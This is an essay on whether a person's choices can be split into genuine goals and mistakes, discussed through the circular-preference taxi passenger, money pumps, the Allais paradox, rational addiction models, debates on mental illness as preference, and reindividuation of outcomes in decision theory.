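# Real goals and irrational means: whether human choices can be divided between them

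## The taxi passenger and what the question asks

Economists, philosophers and psychologists commonly explain a person's behaviour by separating what he wants from how he tries to get it. If someone carries an umbrella through a dry day, they assume he wanted to stay dry and misjudged the weather, rather than that he enjoys carrying umbrellas. The word "mistake" depends on this separation, because a choice can only be a mistake relative to some goal. Any offer to help people get what they really want, when their own choices suggest they want something else, depends on it too. The separation seems harmless in the umbrella case, but for many other choices an observer can draw the line between goal and mistake in more than one place. It is then unclear whether the two exist separately in the person or are only the observer's way of classifying his behaviour.

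When a man keeps paying for taxis round the same three cities, it is difficult to tell whether he has inconsistent wishes about where to be or simply likes riding in taxis.

### Where the passenger comes from

The taxi passenger was originally a driver. In a September 2007 talk on self-improving AI at the Singularity Summit, a conference in San Francisco, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro asked his audience to imagine someone who prefers being in San Francisco to Palo Alto, Berkeley to San Francisco, and Palo Alto to Berkeley (*Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk*, 2007). Such an agent keeps driving in circles, wasting time and energy. Omohundro argued that a machine able to rewrite itself would look for such loops and remove them, whereas people and animals keep any that evolution had no occasion to remove. *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a lecture he gave in Memphis in March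 2008, again describes a driver, but the cities are Memphis, New York and Chicago.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and AI, introduced the taxi when he paraphrased Omohundro, using Oakland, San Jose and San Francisco and a large bill for taxi rides. The paraphrase probably dates from January 2008. In the comments on Yudkowsky's *Zut Allais!* (2008), a post about inconsistent choices between gambles, a reader who lived in New York and longed for Seattle said he had gone there for Christmas and longed for New York. He wondered whether he just needed a taxi to Oakland. Later retellings replace Oakland with Berkeley, have the passenger waste time as well as money, and credit the line to Omohundro.

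A commenter in an online discussion of the case objected that the man might really like riding in taxis between those cities and have no better use for his money. The commenter also gave the natural reply, that such a man is rationally pursuing time in taxis, not failing to settle on a city. But human brains are messy, and the commenter doubted that the distinction between these two men matches a real division in human minds.

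Omohundro's own definitions leave room for the doubt. He called a vulnerability anything that burns up an agent's resources "with no benefit from your perspective", so nobody can say that the driver is wasting petrol without first saying what the driver wants. His other example in the 2007 talk was a male bird that mistook its reflection in a car bumper for a rival and flew at it for hours, then came back every day for a month. Omohundro classed this as a flaw in the bird's preferences, but as he told the story, the bird had a false belief, since there was no rival. He explained that the behaviour was a waste because the bird was not producing more offspring, which is a standard taken from evolution and not from what the bird wanted. The same behaviour could equally be explained by bad preferences, by bad information, or by the bird liking what it was doing.

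### Preferences, utility and a money pump

A preference ranks one option above another. People disagree about whether it is a state of mind or only a pattern in what someone chooses. A person's preferences are transitive if, whenever they prefer A to B and B to C, they also prefer A to C. Circular preferences break this rule. Rabinowicz, in *Money Pump with Foresight*, defines a circle as a finite sequence, of any length, in which the agent strictly prefers each item to the one before it and the first item to the last.

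A utility function gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes. No such function fits the passenger. Suppose that he prefers Berkeley to San Francisco, San Jose to Berkeley, and San Francisco to San Jose. Writing u for the function, we would need

u(Berkeley) > u(San Francisco),
u(San Jose) > u(Berkeley),
u(San Francisco) > u(San Jose),

and chaining the three together gives u(San Francisco) > u(San Francisco), which no number satisfies.

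The standard argument that this is a defect in the man, and not just an inconvenience to the theorist, is the money pump, a series of trades that are each acceptable to the agent but together leave him where he began with less money. Suppose the passenger starts in San Francisco with $300, every ride costs $30, and each of his three preferences is strong enough to be worth the fare. He pays $30 to go to Berkeley. Once there, he would rather be in San Jose, so he pays again. In San Jose he would rather be in San Francisco, so he pays a third time and is back where he started with $210. Since his preferences have not changed, he will keep accepting the same offers, and the tenth ride will leave him in Berkeley with no money, even though he thought each ride was worth the price when he took it.

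The argument works with a single small payment instead of large fares. In Gustafsson's version in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A starts with A, swaps it for C, swaps C for B, and only then pays a small sum to swap B for A. He ends up with what he had at the start, but with less money.

Philosophers also use money pumps to defend expected utility theory, which deals with choices that involve risk, as most real choices do. Under this theory, an agent weights the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and chooses the option with the highest total. *Money-Pump Arguments* lists four axioms: completeness (the agent can compare any two options), transitivity, independence (mixing the same third prospect into both sides of a comparison leaves the ranking unchanged) and continuity (roughly, small enough changes in probability do not overturn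 a strict preference). For gambles with finitely many outcomes, anyone who satisfies all four behaves as if maximising the expected value of a utility function. Gustafsson finds compelling pumps against people who violate completeness, transitivity or independence.

Yudkowsky (2008), in *The Allais Paradox*, gives a pump for independence that costs its victim two cents. The economist Maurice Allais had devised the underlying problem in 1953. With Yudkowsky's figures, most people prefer a certain $24,000 to a 33/34 chance of $27,000, and yet prefer a 33% chance of $27,000 to a 34% chance of $24,000. Set the utility of winning nothing at zero. The first preference then requires

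u($24,000) > (33/34) u($27,000),

and multiplying both sides by 0.34 gives

0.34 u($24,000) > 0.33 u($27,000),

which is the reverse of the second preference. To collect the money, Yudkowsky imagines a switch that selects one prize or the other, and a die roll that ends the game 66% of the time. Before the roll both prizes are long shots, and the victim pays a penny to set the switch to $27,000. If the game survives the roll, $24,000 has become a certainty, and he pays a penny to set the switch back.

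Readers of the post answered much as the taxi-lover's defender does. One wrote that he would gladly pay both pennies and not regret it, because a guarantee is worth having. Another wrote that certainty is itself a form of utility. A third, who sided with Yudkowsky, granted that a sufficiently weird utility function can make anything rational, but asked whether people would still choose the same way once they understood the problem. If the man may count certainty, or time in taxis, among the things he wants, then he lost only what he chose to spend. A money pump therefore cannot show that a man is irrational without a separate claim about what he cares about.

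A passenger's behavior may also fail to reveal that his preferences are circular. If he looks ahead, he may spend $60 getting as far as San Jose, see that the next ride would close the circle, and stay put. His preferences are still circular, but an observer who watched those two rides would find nothing wrong with him, since a man with the transitive ranking San Jose, Berkeley, San Francisco would have taken the same rides.

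Economists often infer preferences from choices by assuming that the chooser is consistent, a method called revealed preference. The method fails for the man who keeps circling if the options are cities, because no consistent ranking of cities would produce his choices. It works if the options are whole afternoons, because he chose an afternoon in taxis over staying home and keeping $90. His choices do not show which set of options is the right one.

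They also don't show what he wants for itself and what he wants as a means. A man who lives in Berkeley, works in San Francisco and spends his weekends in San Jose travels the same loop every week, and nobody would call him confused. His preferences look circular only if the description leaves out the days of the week. His wishes to be in San Francisco on Monday morning and in Berkeley on Monday night don't conflict, and both serve a settled way of life that he values for its own sake.

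### What would make the division real

The talk of joints goes back to Plato's *Phaedrus*, where Socrates recommends dividing a subject into kinds at its natural joints and warns against hacking through a part as a clumsy butcher would. Philosophers now call such kinds natural kinds, classes whose members belong together because of what they are like rather than because of anyone's purpose in sorting them. Gold is the usual example: every atom of it has 79 protons, which helps to explain its density, its colour and why it does not rust. Jade, by contrast, is the jewellers' name for two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, and a chemist who wants to know how a piece will behave has to find out which of the two it is.

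If a person's goals really are distinct from his failures to reach them, as jadeite is distinct from nephrite, then the division between them should pass four tests. The first is that only one division should fit him. The passenger's rides fit at least three. His preferences among cities may be circular and he may act on them faithfully, he may love taxis and indulge that love sensibly, or he may want to stay at home and act on that wish extremely badly. If nothing favours one of these explanations over the others, there is no real division between his goals and his failures.

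The division should also predict his choices in situations that weren't used to draw it. If someone offers him a free train between the three cities, he should accept if he wants to be in the cities and decline if he wants taxi rides. He should do the reverse if the offer is a taxi ride round the block. An observer who has to invent a new goal after each offer, such as wanting only long taxi rides, hasn't predicted the passenger's choices.

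The distinction between the man's goal and his error should not depend on who is judging. His wife may call the taxi rides a compulsion, and the taxi firm may call them a hobby. If they agree on every fact about him and differ only over what is worth wanting, then the distinction depends on their values, not on anything about him. Judging Omohundro's bird by its offspring has the same problem.

Finally, the division should correspond to something in the person. One state might determine where he wants to be, and it could change while his reasoning stayed the same. His reasoning might depend on a separate process, which a drug or an injury could impair without changing what he wants.

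People who argue about the passenger often conflate the claims that the division exists, that behaviour reveals it, and that it is sharp. One can accept the first without accepting the other two. If a thermostat's dial is set to 20 degrees and its sensor reads two degrees too low, the room settles at 22. The room also settles at 22 if the dial is set to 22 and the sensor is accurate. Someone who can only watch the room's temperature cannot tell which thermostat he has, but there is a fact about it, which he could learn by opening the case. A simpler thermostat has no dial, only a metal strip that bends far enough at 22 degrees to break the circuit. The room still settles at 22, but no part of this device is a target of 20 and no part is an error of two degrees. There is no answer to which description is true of it, unless we appeal to what the manufacturer meant to build, which is a fact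 about the manufacturer. Behaviour, like the room's temperature, cannot show whether people are more like the thermostat with the dial or the one with the strip.

The division between goals and means can be real without being sharp, just as day differs from night even though night has no exact first moment. The passenger may want to be in San Jose, enjoy the ride a little, and keep going partly out of habit, in proportions that shift over the afternoon. Unclear cases like this do not prove that the division is unreal, and the easy case of the umbrella does not prove that every choice has a correct division.

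There are roughly five views on this. Machine learning researchers who try to infer goals from behaviour have proved that even a complete rule for what someone would do in every situation fits many different pairings of goals and failings. One of their proposals is to choose between these pairings using the passenger's wishes about his own wishes. Some philosophers hold that having a goal is a matter of degree, and that a creature has a goal to the extent that treating it as having one predicts what it does. Many behavioural economists think people have true preferences and make mistakes in acting on them. Critics of behavioural economics deny that there is a rational agent with tidy preferences beneath people's actual choices. An older tradition in economics holds that every choice is rational once we know what the chooser wants and what he gives up to get it. On that view the passenger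 has made no mistake, and we only need to find out what he gets from the rides.

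## The view that every choice is rational once its goals and costs are known

Some economists hold that a choice looks irrational only when the observer has left out a goal or a cost. Outsiders rarely know all of a person's goals and costs. A shopper who pays the first price he sees, for example, may look careless to someone who doesn't know that his bus leaves in four minutes. These economists treat cases like his as normal, so they think the right response to the taxi passenger is to keep looking for whatever makes each ride worth $30 to him. The main attraction of the view is practical, since it gives economists a reason to keep investigating a puzzling choice that they might otherwise call irrational, and they may find the explanation.

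### Stable tastes

The most ambitious version of this view is in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, by the Chicago economists Stigler and Becker (1977). The title is a Latin saying that there is no arguing about tastes, which people usually take as advice to drop a dispute once it comes down to what each side likes. Stigler and Becker proposed that tastes are like the Rocky Mountains, which nobody argues about because they are the same for everyone and don't change from year to year. If two people behave differently, or one person changes his behaviour, the economist should look for a difference in prices or incomes and never explain it by a difference in tastes. They granted that nobody could prove this directly, and wanted readers to judge it by whether it led to more useful results than the alternative.

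Stigler and Becker applied the proposal to tastes for what they called commodities, such as the appreciation of music. It would sound absurd if applied to tastes for things in shops, since some people buy opera tickets and others don't. In their theory, people produce commodities for themselves from the things they buy, their own time and their skills. The shadow price of a commodity is what it costs a particular person to produce one more unit of it. Two people who face the same shop prices can have very different shadow prices.

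The Victorian economist Alfred Marshall noticed that the more good music a man hears, the stronger his taste for it is likely to become. Stigler and Becker explained this without assuming that his tastes change. Listening builds a skill, which they called consumption capital, so a practised listener gets more appreciation from an hour with a string quartet than a beginner does. Because he needs less time to get the same appreciation, he consumes more of it.

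Heroin works the opposite way in their account, because past use lowers the euphoria that a dose produces. Suppose that one dose a day yields ten units of euphoria at first and only five a year later. The user may settle for eight units, since euphoria now costs more, but he needs 1.6 doses to get them. His heroin use has risen by 60% and his euphoria has fallen by 20%, though his tastes have not changed. His use rises only if his demand for euphoria is not very sensitive to its price. Stigler and Becker concluded that a tax on a harmful addictive good would do little to reduce addicts' use of it and would mainly take their money.

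The theory allows for mistaken beliefs. Stigler and Becker accepted that an advertisement may lead a household to believe, correctly or incorrectly, that a product yields more of some commodity than the household had thought. A man who buys a useless tonic is then maximising given what he believes, and his mistake, like that of Omohundro's bird, lies in the belief.

### Rational addiction and its tests

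Becker and Murphy (1988), in *A Theory of Rational Addiction*, developed the heroin case into a full mathematical model and claimed that even strong addictions are usually rational. By this they meant that the addict looks ahead and carries out a consistent plan that maximises his utility over time. At each moment his utility depends on how much he consumes of the addictive good (c), on how much he consumes of everything else, and on a stock (S) that his past consumption has left in him. In the simplest version, use adds to the stock and the stock decays at a constant rate δ:

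rate of change of S = c − δS.

A large stock of past smoking makes a smoker worse off overall, but it also makes the next cigarette worth more to him. If he is rational, he counts the future harm as part of the price of each cigarette, along with what he pays in the shop. Becker and Murphy call a person potentially addicted if consuming more now would lead him to consume more later. In their model this holds exactly when

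(σ + 2δ)α_cs > −α_ss.

Here σ is the rate at which he discounts the future, and α_cs is how much past use raises the value of another unit now. The term α_ss is negative and measures how much worse each addition to the stock is than the one before. People who care little about the future give little weight to the mounting damage, so they are more likely to become addicted to harmful goods.

The model accounts for several facts that people often cite as proof that addicts are out of control. In a strong addiction, a small push can send consumption up to heavy use or down to nothing, so the model predicts that strong addicts will quit abruptly rather than gradually. A period of unusual stress, such as a soldier's service in Vietnam, can build up a large enough stock of past consumption to keep him using heroin after the stress has ended. A rational addict can also be unhappy. He may have started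 because of a divorce or a death, and Becker and Murphy claim only that he would be even unhappier if someone stopped him.

They also derived a prediction that separates their addict from one who ignores the future: if people expect the price of cigarettes to rise next year, they will smoke less now. The reasoning is easiest to follow over two years. Let c₁ and c₂ be the number of cigarettes a man smokes per day this year and next, and suppose that his best choices satisfy

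c₁ = 6 + ½c₂
c₂ = 6 + ½c₁.

Smoking more this year raises next year's smoking because the habit makes later cigarettes worth more. Expecting to smoke more next year also raises this year's smoking, because a smoker who looks ahead gains more from building up a habit he will use. The solution is 12 cigarettes a day in both years. Suppose the government announces a tax for next year, large enough to reduce the 6 in the equation for c₂ to 3. The solution becomes c₁ = 10 and c₂ = 8, so he cuts down by two cigarettes a day at once, although today's price has not changed. A smoker who ignored the future would not cut down until the tax took effect.

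Becker and Murphy, with the economist Michael Grossman, tested this in 1994 on cigarette sales in American states from 1955 to 1985. They found that sales were lower when the price was going to rise the following year. Gruber and Köszegi (2001), in *Is Addiction "Rational"?*, showed that this finding was weak. Smokers could hardly have known about most of the price rises a year ahead, since state legislatures passed only eight of 160 tax increases between 1973 and 1996 at least a year before they took effect. When Gruber and Köszegi allowed each state its own trend over time, the result reversed, and a higher tax next year went with more smoking this year.

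Gruber and Köszegi's own test used the gap between the day a legislature passes a tax increase and the day it takes effect. From 1989, American birth records included how much the mother smoked, which gave them roughly four million observations a year. Mothers smoked less once their state had passed an increase, before anyone had to pay it. The estimated drop was 1.8% for a tax that would raise the price by 10%, and allowing for separate state trends reduced the estimate by about a fifth. Cigarette sales rose before tax increases took effect because people stocked up. In California they went from 6.68 packs per head in November 1988 to 8.71 in December, the month before a 25-cent tax increase. The mothers' response is good evidence that they look ahead, but women who have just given birth are not typical smokers, and other groups may look ahead less. Chaloupka (1990), in *Rational Addictive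 Behavior and Cigarette Smoking*, found that younger and less educated people behaved much more myopically.

A smoker can look ahead and still fail to carry out a consistent plan. Gruber and Köszegi built a second model in which the smoker looks ahead but is time-inconsistent, meaning that what he wants now for next week differs from what he will want when next week comes. Suppose that he counts everything after today at half its value, and that a cigarette gives him 6 units of pleasure at once and 10 units of harm later. For today's cigarette, the pleasure counts as 6 and the harm as 5, so he smokes it. For tomorrow's, the pleasure counts as 3 and the harm as 5, so he resolves to stop tomorrow. But when tomorrow comes, the pleasure counts as 6 again, and he smokes. He will also cut down when a legislature announces a tax for next year, because he gives next year some weight, and Gruber and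 Köszegi could not tell the two kinds of smoker apart in their data.

The models differ on whether smokers are making a mistake. If Becker and Murphy are right, taxing cigarettes beyond the harm smokers do to others only makes smokers worse off. In Gruber and Köszegi's model, smokers also harm their own later selves, by about $30 a pack, and the best tax is at least a dollar a pack higher than one based only on harm to others.

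Some evidence other than prices suggests that smokers are time-inconsistent. People who are trying to quit make bets with others, or tell their friends so that failure will be embarrassing. A time-consistent smoker would have no reason to make smoking less pleasant in these ways. Many smokers also predict their own behaviour badly. Gruber and Köszegi cite a survey of American high school seniors who smoked, in which 56% said that they would not be smoking five years later, but only 31% had quit by then. Among those who smoked more than a pack a day, 74% of the ones who expected to stop were smoking five years later, compared with 72% of the ones who expected to continue. Gruber and Köszegi acknowledge that smokers could also fail repeatedly because they are still learning how hard it is to quit, but they doubt that anyone learns so slowly.

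Reported well-being provides another test of rational addiction, because a tobacco tax should make a rational addict feel worse but may make a time-inconsistent one feel better. *Anti-smoking policies and smoker well-being* (2015), which analyses a British panel from 1991 to 2008, gives some support to the view that tobacco taxes benefit smokers themselves. A defender of rational addiction could reply that smokers are not trying to maximise their reported well-being, but would then have to explain what they are maximising.

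Rogeberg (2004), in *Taking Absurd Theories Seriously*, attacked the whole approach and called such theories "empirically unfalsifiable". Economists had used them to derive consumption that rises, falls, stays level, moves in cycles or varies chaotically, as well as quitting that is sudden or gradual. A theorist can choose how a smoker ranks one stock of past smoking against another and support the choice with any plausible story. Rogeberg argued that a framework this flexible can reproduce a pattern without capturing its cause, and he called the results mock explanations.

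The charge is too strong when made against the 1988 model, because the mothers could have ignored the announced taxes and did not. It is fairer when made against the assumption of stable tastes behind the model. Stigler and Becker derived from that assumption that the use of harmful addictive goods would barely respond to price. Becker and Murphy derived from the same assumption that the long-run response tends to be larger the more addictive the good. The assumption is therefore compatible with whatever addicts do when the price goes up.

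Rogeberg's point about welfare is harder to answer. As he noted in *Addiction Classics* (2020), the model became a standard tool for economists, and it implies that addiction needs no more government attention than any other consumption choice. But a correct prediction about taxes doesn't show that a smoker is better off smoking. Economists sometimes defend an unrealistic model by saying that people behave as if it were true and that they only want accurate predictions from it. If a smoker only behaves as if he were solving Becker and Murphy's problem, though, his choice is best for him only if he actually faces that problem.

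### Preference or constraint

Economists explain choices by preferences and constraints: what a person wants, and what his money, time and body allow him to do. In *The Economics of Szasz* (2006), the economist Bryan Caplan built on the work of the psychiatrist Thomas Szasz and applied this division to psychiatry. He argued that most mental illnesses are better modelled as extreme preferences than as diseases that constrain people. In a 2018 Econlib post, he wrote that physical illness is about what you are able to do, while mental illness is about what you want to do. On this view, an alcoholic who says he can't stop drinking is like a guest who says he can't come to a party when he would rather do something else.

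Caplan's criterion is his Gun-to-the-Head Test, which he restates in *Scott Alexander on Mental Illness*, a post in his newsletter, Bet On It. If pointing a gun at an alcoholic would make him stop drinking, he was able to stop all along and preferred not to. If the gun would change nothing, he very probably cannot stop. An outline of the debate on Econlib contrasts a diabetic, who cannot normalise his insulin levels at gunpoint, with an overeater, who can put down the doughnut. Caplan also cites evidence that people with a wide range of supposed mental illnesses respond to ordinary incentives. In Bet On It's *Mental Illness and Behaviorism*, he claims that weird preferences usually explain weird behaviour better than illness does, though he doesn't say that the category of mental illness is false.

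The psychiatrist Scott Alexander replied in *Contra Caplan on Mental Illness*, on his blog Slate Star Codex. He agreed with Caplan that neurobiology alone cannot settle the matter, since ordinary tastes also have causes in the genes and the brain. He instead attacked the division between preferences and constraints, beginning with a woman called Alice who has always had trouble concentrating. Threatening someone like Alice with a gun might well get her through an hour's work, but that wouldn't show that concentrating is as easy for her as for other people, or that she could keep it up every day for a year.

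The difficulty is clearer with physical illness, which is Alexander's first counterargument in Astral Codex Ten's *Sure, Whatever, Let's Try Another Contra Caplan On Mental Illness*. A man in bed with the flu would probably get up if someone held a gun to his head, so by the test he merely prefers to lie down. Caplan replies, in a passage Alexander quotes in Slate Star Codex's *Contra Contra Contra Caplan On Psych* (2020), that physical illness often both constrains behaviour and changes preferences. When Caplan is ill, for instance, the most he can bench press goes down, and no incentive will raise it.

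This answer allows the flu to count as an illness, but it weakens the argument about alcoholics. If an illness can work partly by changing what a person wants, then an alcoholic who responds to incentives may still be ill. Caplan must also show that nothing constrains the alcoholic, and the gun test cannot show this because it detects only constraints that no incentive can overcome.

Strong incentives can separate what a person is unable to do from what he could do at some sacrifice, but not the various reasons why someone who could stop doesn't. Threatened with a gun, the taxi passenger would get out of the taxi whether he loved taxis, had circular preferences or had never added up the fares. The man with the umbrella would also leave it at home, although he carries it only because he misjudged the weather. The threat also changes the options. If an alcoholic would rather live without a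 drink than die with one, we still don't know how he ranks drinking and sobriety when nobody is threatening him. We could learn more from smaller incentives, by finding out how much money keeps him sober for an evening and whether the same amount per evening still works after a month.

The evidence about incentives also fits weakness of will, which Caplan's division leaves out. Edmund Henden (2013) reports that many philosophers class addiction as weakness of will rather than compulsion, because addicts seem able to refrain. A weak-willed person freely does what he judges it better not to do. An alcoholic of this kind passes Caplan's test even though he is acting against his own judgment.

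### Goals that people do not acknowledge

Caplan's alcoholic knows that he wants a drink, but Kevin Simler and Robin Hanson argued in *The Elephant in the Brain* (2018) that people hide some of their motives from themselves. In their view, much of what people do in medicine, education, charity and politics serves to gain status or show loyalty, though people sincerely give nobler reasons for it. They argued that this self-deception is useful because people deceive others more convincingly when they believe what they are saying.

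Fashion may be a simple case. Stigler and Becker suggested that people get social distinction from fashionable goods, whatever they say about liking the new style. That would explain why fashion concentrates on visible goods that don't last long. There are fashions in clothes but not in car pistons, and more in furniture than in houses. Stigler and Becker also expected people in rich countries to follow fashion more closely than people in poor ones, even with the same tastes, because a person has to spend more to stand out when his neighbours spend more.

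An observer who proposes a hidden motive contradicts what the person says about himself, so he needs more evidence than that the motive would explain the behaviour. He can look for cases in which the stated goal and the suspected one would lead to different behaviour. Suppose the passenger says he is looking for a city to live in, and a friend suspects he rides for the company of one particular driver. If the passenger stays at home on the driver's days off, and keeps riding after signing a lease in Berkeley, the friend is probably right. Similarly, a donor who says he only wants to help the poor should give as much when nobody will hear of it. If he gives less but doesn't stop, he probably wants both to help and to be seen helping, and the difference between the two sums roughly measures how much the audience matters to him.

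Such evidence shows which goal guides the behaviour, but not whether the person would accept that goal as his own. The passenger might be glad to learn why he keeps taking taxis, or he might be embarrassed and stop.

### The cost of thinking

Thinking takes time and effort, and an observer who leaves them out will see mistakes where there are only savings. Stigler and Becker explained habit this way. Because it is costly to gather information and apply it to a new situation, doing what one usually does is often more efficient than deciding afresh. The cognitive scientists Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths turned the idea into a general method in *Resource-Rational Analysis* (2020). A researcher who uses it describes the problem a person faces, lists the ways of thinking available to him along with their costs, and works out which of them maximises

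expected utility of the resulting choice − expected cost of the thinking.

The researcher then compares this optimum with what people do, and revises the assumptions if the two don't match.

Suppose a taxi from the nearest rank costs $30. Comparing fares would save the passenger $3 on average, but it would take time worth $5 to him. He is therefore $2 better off on average if he doesn't compare, although someone who looked only at the fares would think he was wasting $3 a ride.

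One comparison can also serve for several rides. Stigler and Becker worked out how often a consumer should search for a better price if each search costs C, the price he finds is p, and that price then creeps up by a fraction g with each purchase. The best number of purchases between searches is roughly

√(2C / gp).

If the passenger finds a company that charges $30 and then raises its fare by 1% a ride, the formula gives √(10/0.3), or about 5.8, so he should compare fares about every six rides. On the rides in between, he will appear to be taking the same taxi out of habit and ignoring cheaper ones.

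Lieder, Griffiths and two colleagues had already tested a prediction of this kind in experiments published in 2018. People estimating a number tend to stay too close to the figure they started from, which psychologists call anchoring. If they stop adjusting because more thought isn't worth the time, they should adjust less when the penalty for taking time is higher, and more when the penalty for errors is higher. The experiments confirmed both predictions. If anchoring were simply an inability to adjust, there would be no reason to expect either result.

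The method can't be used to find out what the passenger wants, because the researcher has to know his goal already to decide which way of thinking is best for him. We counted $3 as a saving because we assumed he would rather keep his money, and $5 as a cost because we assumed he had better things to do than compare fares. If he enjoyed hunting for bargains enough to bring the cost down to $1, comparing would be best by $2. An observer who sees him ride without comparing could conclude that he values his time highly, that he doesn't care about money, or that he does care about money and reasons badly.

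Once we specify a goal, though, the effort of thinking is not always a good excuse for not doing it. If the passenger wants only to be in the city he likes best, going round the circle three times costs him $270, and he could notice the loop with a few minutes' thought. Not thinking would make sense only if those minutes were worth more than $270 to him.

Resource-rational analysis is open to an objection much like Rogeberg's. Researchers who choose the costs and the list of possible methods after seeing the behaviour can make almost any error look optimal, so they need to measure the costs separately, for example by timing people. The analysis also risks a regress, because working out the best way to think about a problem may take more thought than the problem itself. A defender can answer that evolution and learning may find good methods without anyone working them out. But these methods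 may suit familiar problems much better than new ones, and a person who applies them to a new problem may be making a mistake.

### When a new goal or cost is a discovery

Stigler and Becker complained that unstable tastes gave economists "endless degrees of freedom" and disguised failures of analysis. Rogeberg makes much the same complaint about stocks of past consumption. Both complaints are fair when someone invents an explanation after seeing the behaviour and never tests it. Anyone can make a set of choices consistent by describing the outcomes finely enough, so the fact that some goal would make the passenger's rides rational is no evidence that he has that goal.

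Saying that he has a taste for riding in circles only repeats what we saw him do, but if we say that he doesn't compare fares because it takes too long, we can predict what he would do in other circumstances. If he gets a phone that shows the cheapest taxi at a glance, he should start taking that taxi. If he still pays $30, time was not his reason, and an observer who then proposes that he also dislikes reading screens has to find another situation in which that dislike would show.

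The new prediction should also separate the explanation from its rivals. The mothers who smoked less after a tax announcement were looking ahead, but time-inconsistent smokers would have done the same, so the drop in smoking doesn't show whether they were following a consistent plan. Bets against oneself separate the two models, and they count against Becker and Murphy's. A defender could keep the consistent plan by adding a taste for keeping promises to oneself, but would then have to show that smokers who make such bets keep other promises to themselves more often than people who don't bet. If the taste appears only when they try to quit smoking, it explains no more than their wish to quit does.

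## How finely a goal may be described

The taxi passenger's choices stop being circular if an observer describes each outcome as including the city he turned down. Being in Berkeley after refusing San Francisco and being in Berkeley after refusing San Jose then count as different outcomes. Transitivity allows this because it constrains how a person ranks outcomes but does not specify what counts as a single outcome. An observer who may draw such distinctions freely can make any choices look consistent.

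### Why consistency alone forbids nothing

Write "Berkeley/San Francisco" for being in Berkeley when San Francisco was the alternative, and ≻ for "he prefers". The passenger's three choices are then

Berkeley/San Francisco ≻ San Francisco/Berkeley
San Jose/Berkeley ≻ Berkeley/San Jose
San Francisco/San Jose ≻ San Jose/San Francisco.

These lines contain six outcomes, each appearing only once. A circle of preferences has to return to an earlier outcome, so these preferences cannot form one. A utility function that gives 1 to every outcome on the left and 0 to every outcome on the right fits them.

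The same proof covers any number of options. A relabelled outcome includes both members of a pair, so it can appear only when the person faces that pair. A function that gives 1 to whatever he takes and 0 to whatever he refuses will therefore always fit his choices. Leaving ties aside, there are eight ways to choose from the three pairs of cities. Six follow a ranking of the cities, and two go in a circle. Transitivity therefore excludes a quarter of the patterns if the outcomes are cities, but none if they are relabelled.

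An observer can often manage with fewer labels. Filipović (2024), in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, removes a circle of three by splitting only one of its members. If we split Berkeley, the passenger's ranking becomes

Berkeley/San Francisco ≻ San Francisco ≻ San Jose ≻ Berkeley/San Jose.

A preference can be described more finely by specifying its date as well as its alternatives. In *The Utility-Maximizing Model of Rationality*, Piper describes a man called Cyril who chooses F over G, then G over H, then H over F. We can still call Cyril consistent if we say that he had changed his mind by the third choice, and by then ranked H above G and G above F. Since we can say this about any series of choices, no behaviour could show that someone's preferences violate transitivity. The psychologist Ward Edwards dismissed this argument as a quibble in 1954, because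 the theory of choice becomes "empty" unless we assume that tastes stay constant during an experiment. Piper replies that the dismissal doesn't follow as obviously as Edwards thought.

Edwards gave a good reason for wanting the assumption to be true, but no evidence that it is. Repeating the choices can provide some evidence. If the passenger leaves for San Jose every time he reaches Berkeley, it is hard to believe that he keeps changing his mind. He more likely has one stable set of wishes, and what he wants next depends on where he is.

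### When a finer description is right

We can't avoid the problem by insisting on cities, because some fine distinctions are plainly correct. The economist Amartya Sen described a guest who won't take the last apple from a bowl, although he would take an apple if there were two. *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory* (Mamou 2018) gives a version in which the guest picks one of two pieces of fruit and his host keeps the other. He takes a big apple over an orange, and an orange over a small apple, but between the two apples he politely takes the small one. His choices form a circle, yet nobody would think him confused, because taking the big apple is rude if it leaves his host the small one but not if it leaves an orange.

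The philosopher John Broome invented a similar character called Maurice. As Filipović tells the story, Maurice would rather stay at home than visit Rome, because cities bore him. He would rather visit Rome than go mountaineering, because mountaineering frightens him. But he would rather go mountaineering than stay at home, because staying at home when he could have climbed would be cowardly. Choosing Rome over the mountains does not strike him as cowardly, since a trip to Rome is a cultured thing to do. Once we split staying at home into two outcomes, his ranking is

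home without cowardice ≻ Rome ≻ mountaineering ≻ home with cowardice.

Filipović contrasts Maurice with an investor called Herb, who wants only a higher return. Herb prefers Fiat shares to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen, and Volkswagen to Fiat. His only reason is that he hates the idea of buying certain shares when certain others are available. His ranking becomes transitive if we treat "Fiat when the alternative is Renault" and "Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen" as different options, as we did for Maurice. But a Fiat share pays the same return whichever share Herb turned down, so the distinction is irrelevant to his stated goal.

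Even ordinary preferences need finer descriptions than people usually give. A woman who says she prefers apples to pears doesn't mean rotten apples. If she corrects herself and says fresh apples, she may still prefer a juicy pear to a fresh but dry apple. *Rational Powers in Action II*, a post on a philosophy blog, claims that someone can always find another such exception. If so, no description of a goal is complete, and we need some way to tell a correction like hers from an excuse like Herb's.

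### Disappointment and the Allais paradox

Similar redescriptions can make seemingly irrational choices about risk count as rational. In the Allais paradox, most people prefer a certain $24,000 to a 33/34 chance of $27,000, but they also prefer a 33% chance of $27,000 to a 34% chance of $24,000. No utility function for money fits both preferences.

The conflict depends on treating all ways of winning nothing as the same outcome. A reader of *The Allais Paradox* pointed out that someone who turns down a certain $24,000 and loses knows that he would have won if he had chosen differently. Someone who loses on a 33% chance can tell himself that he would probably have lost anyway. Let d be how bad the disappointment is in the first case. If winning nothing otherwise has a utility of zero, the two preferences require

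34 u($24,000) > 33 u($27,000) − d
34 u($24,000) < 33 u($27,000),

and both hold if d is greater than 33 u($27,000) − 34 u($24,000).

If every thousand dollars is worth one unit of utility, d must be greater than 891 − 816 = 75, so he would have to dread the disappointment more than losing $75,000. If the extra $3,000 matters less to him, the dread can be weaker. With utilities of 100 for $24,000 and 104 for $27,000, for instance, d only has to be greater than 32, about a third of the value of winning $24,000.

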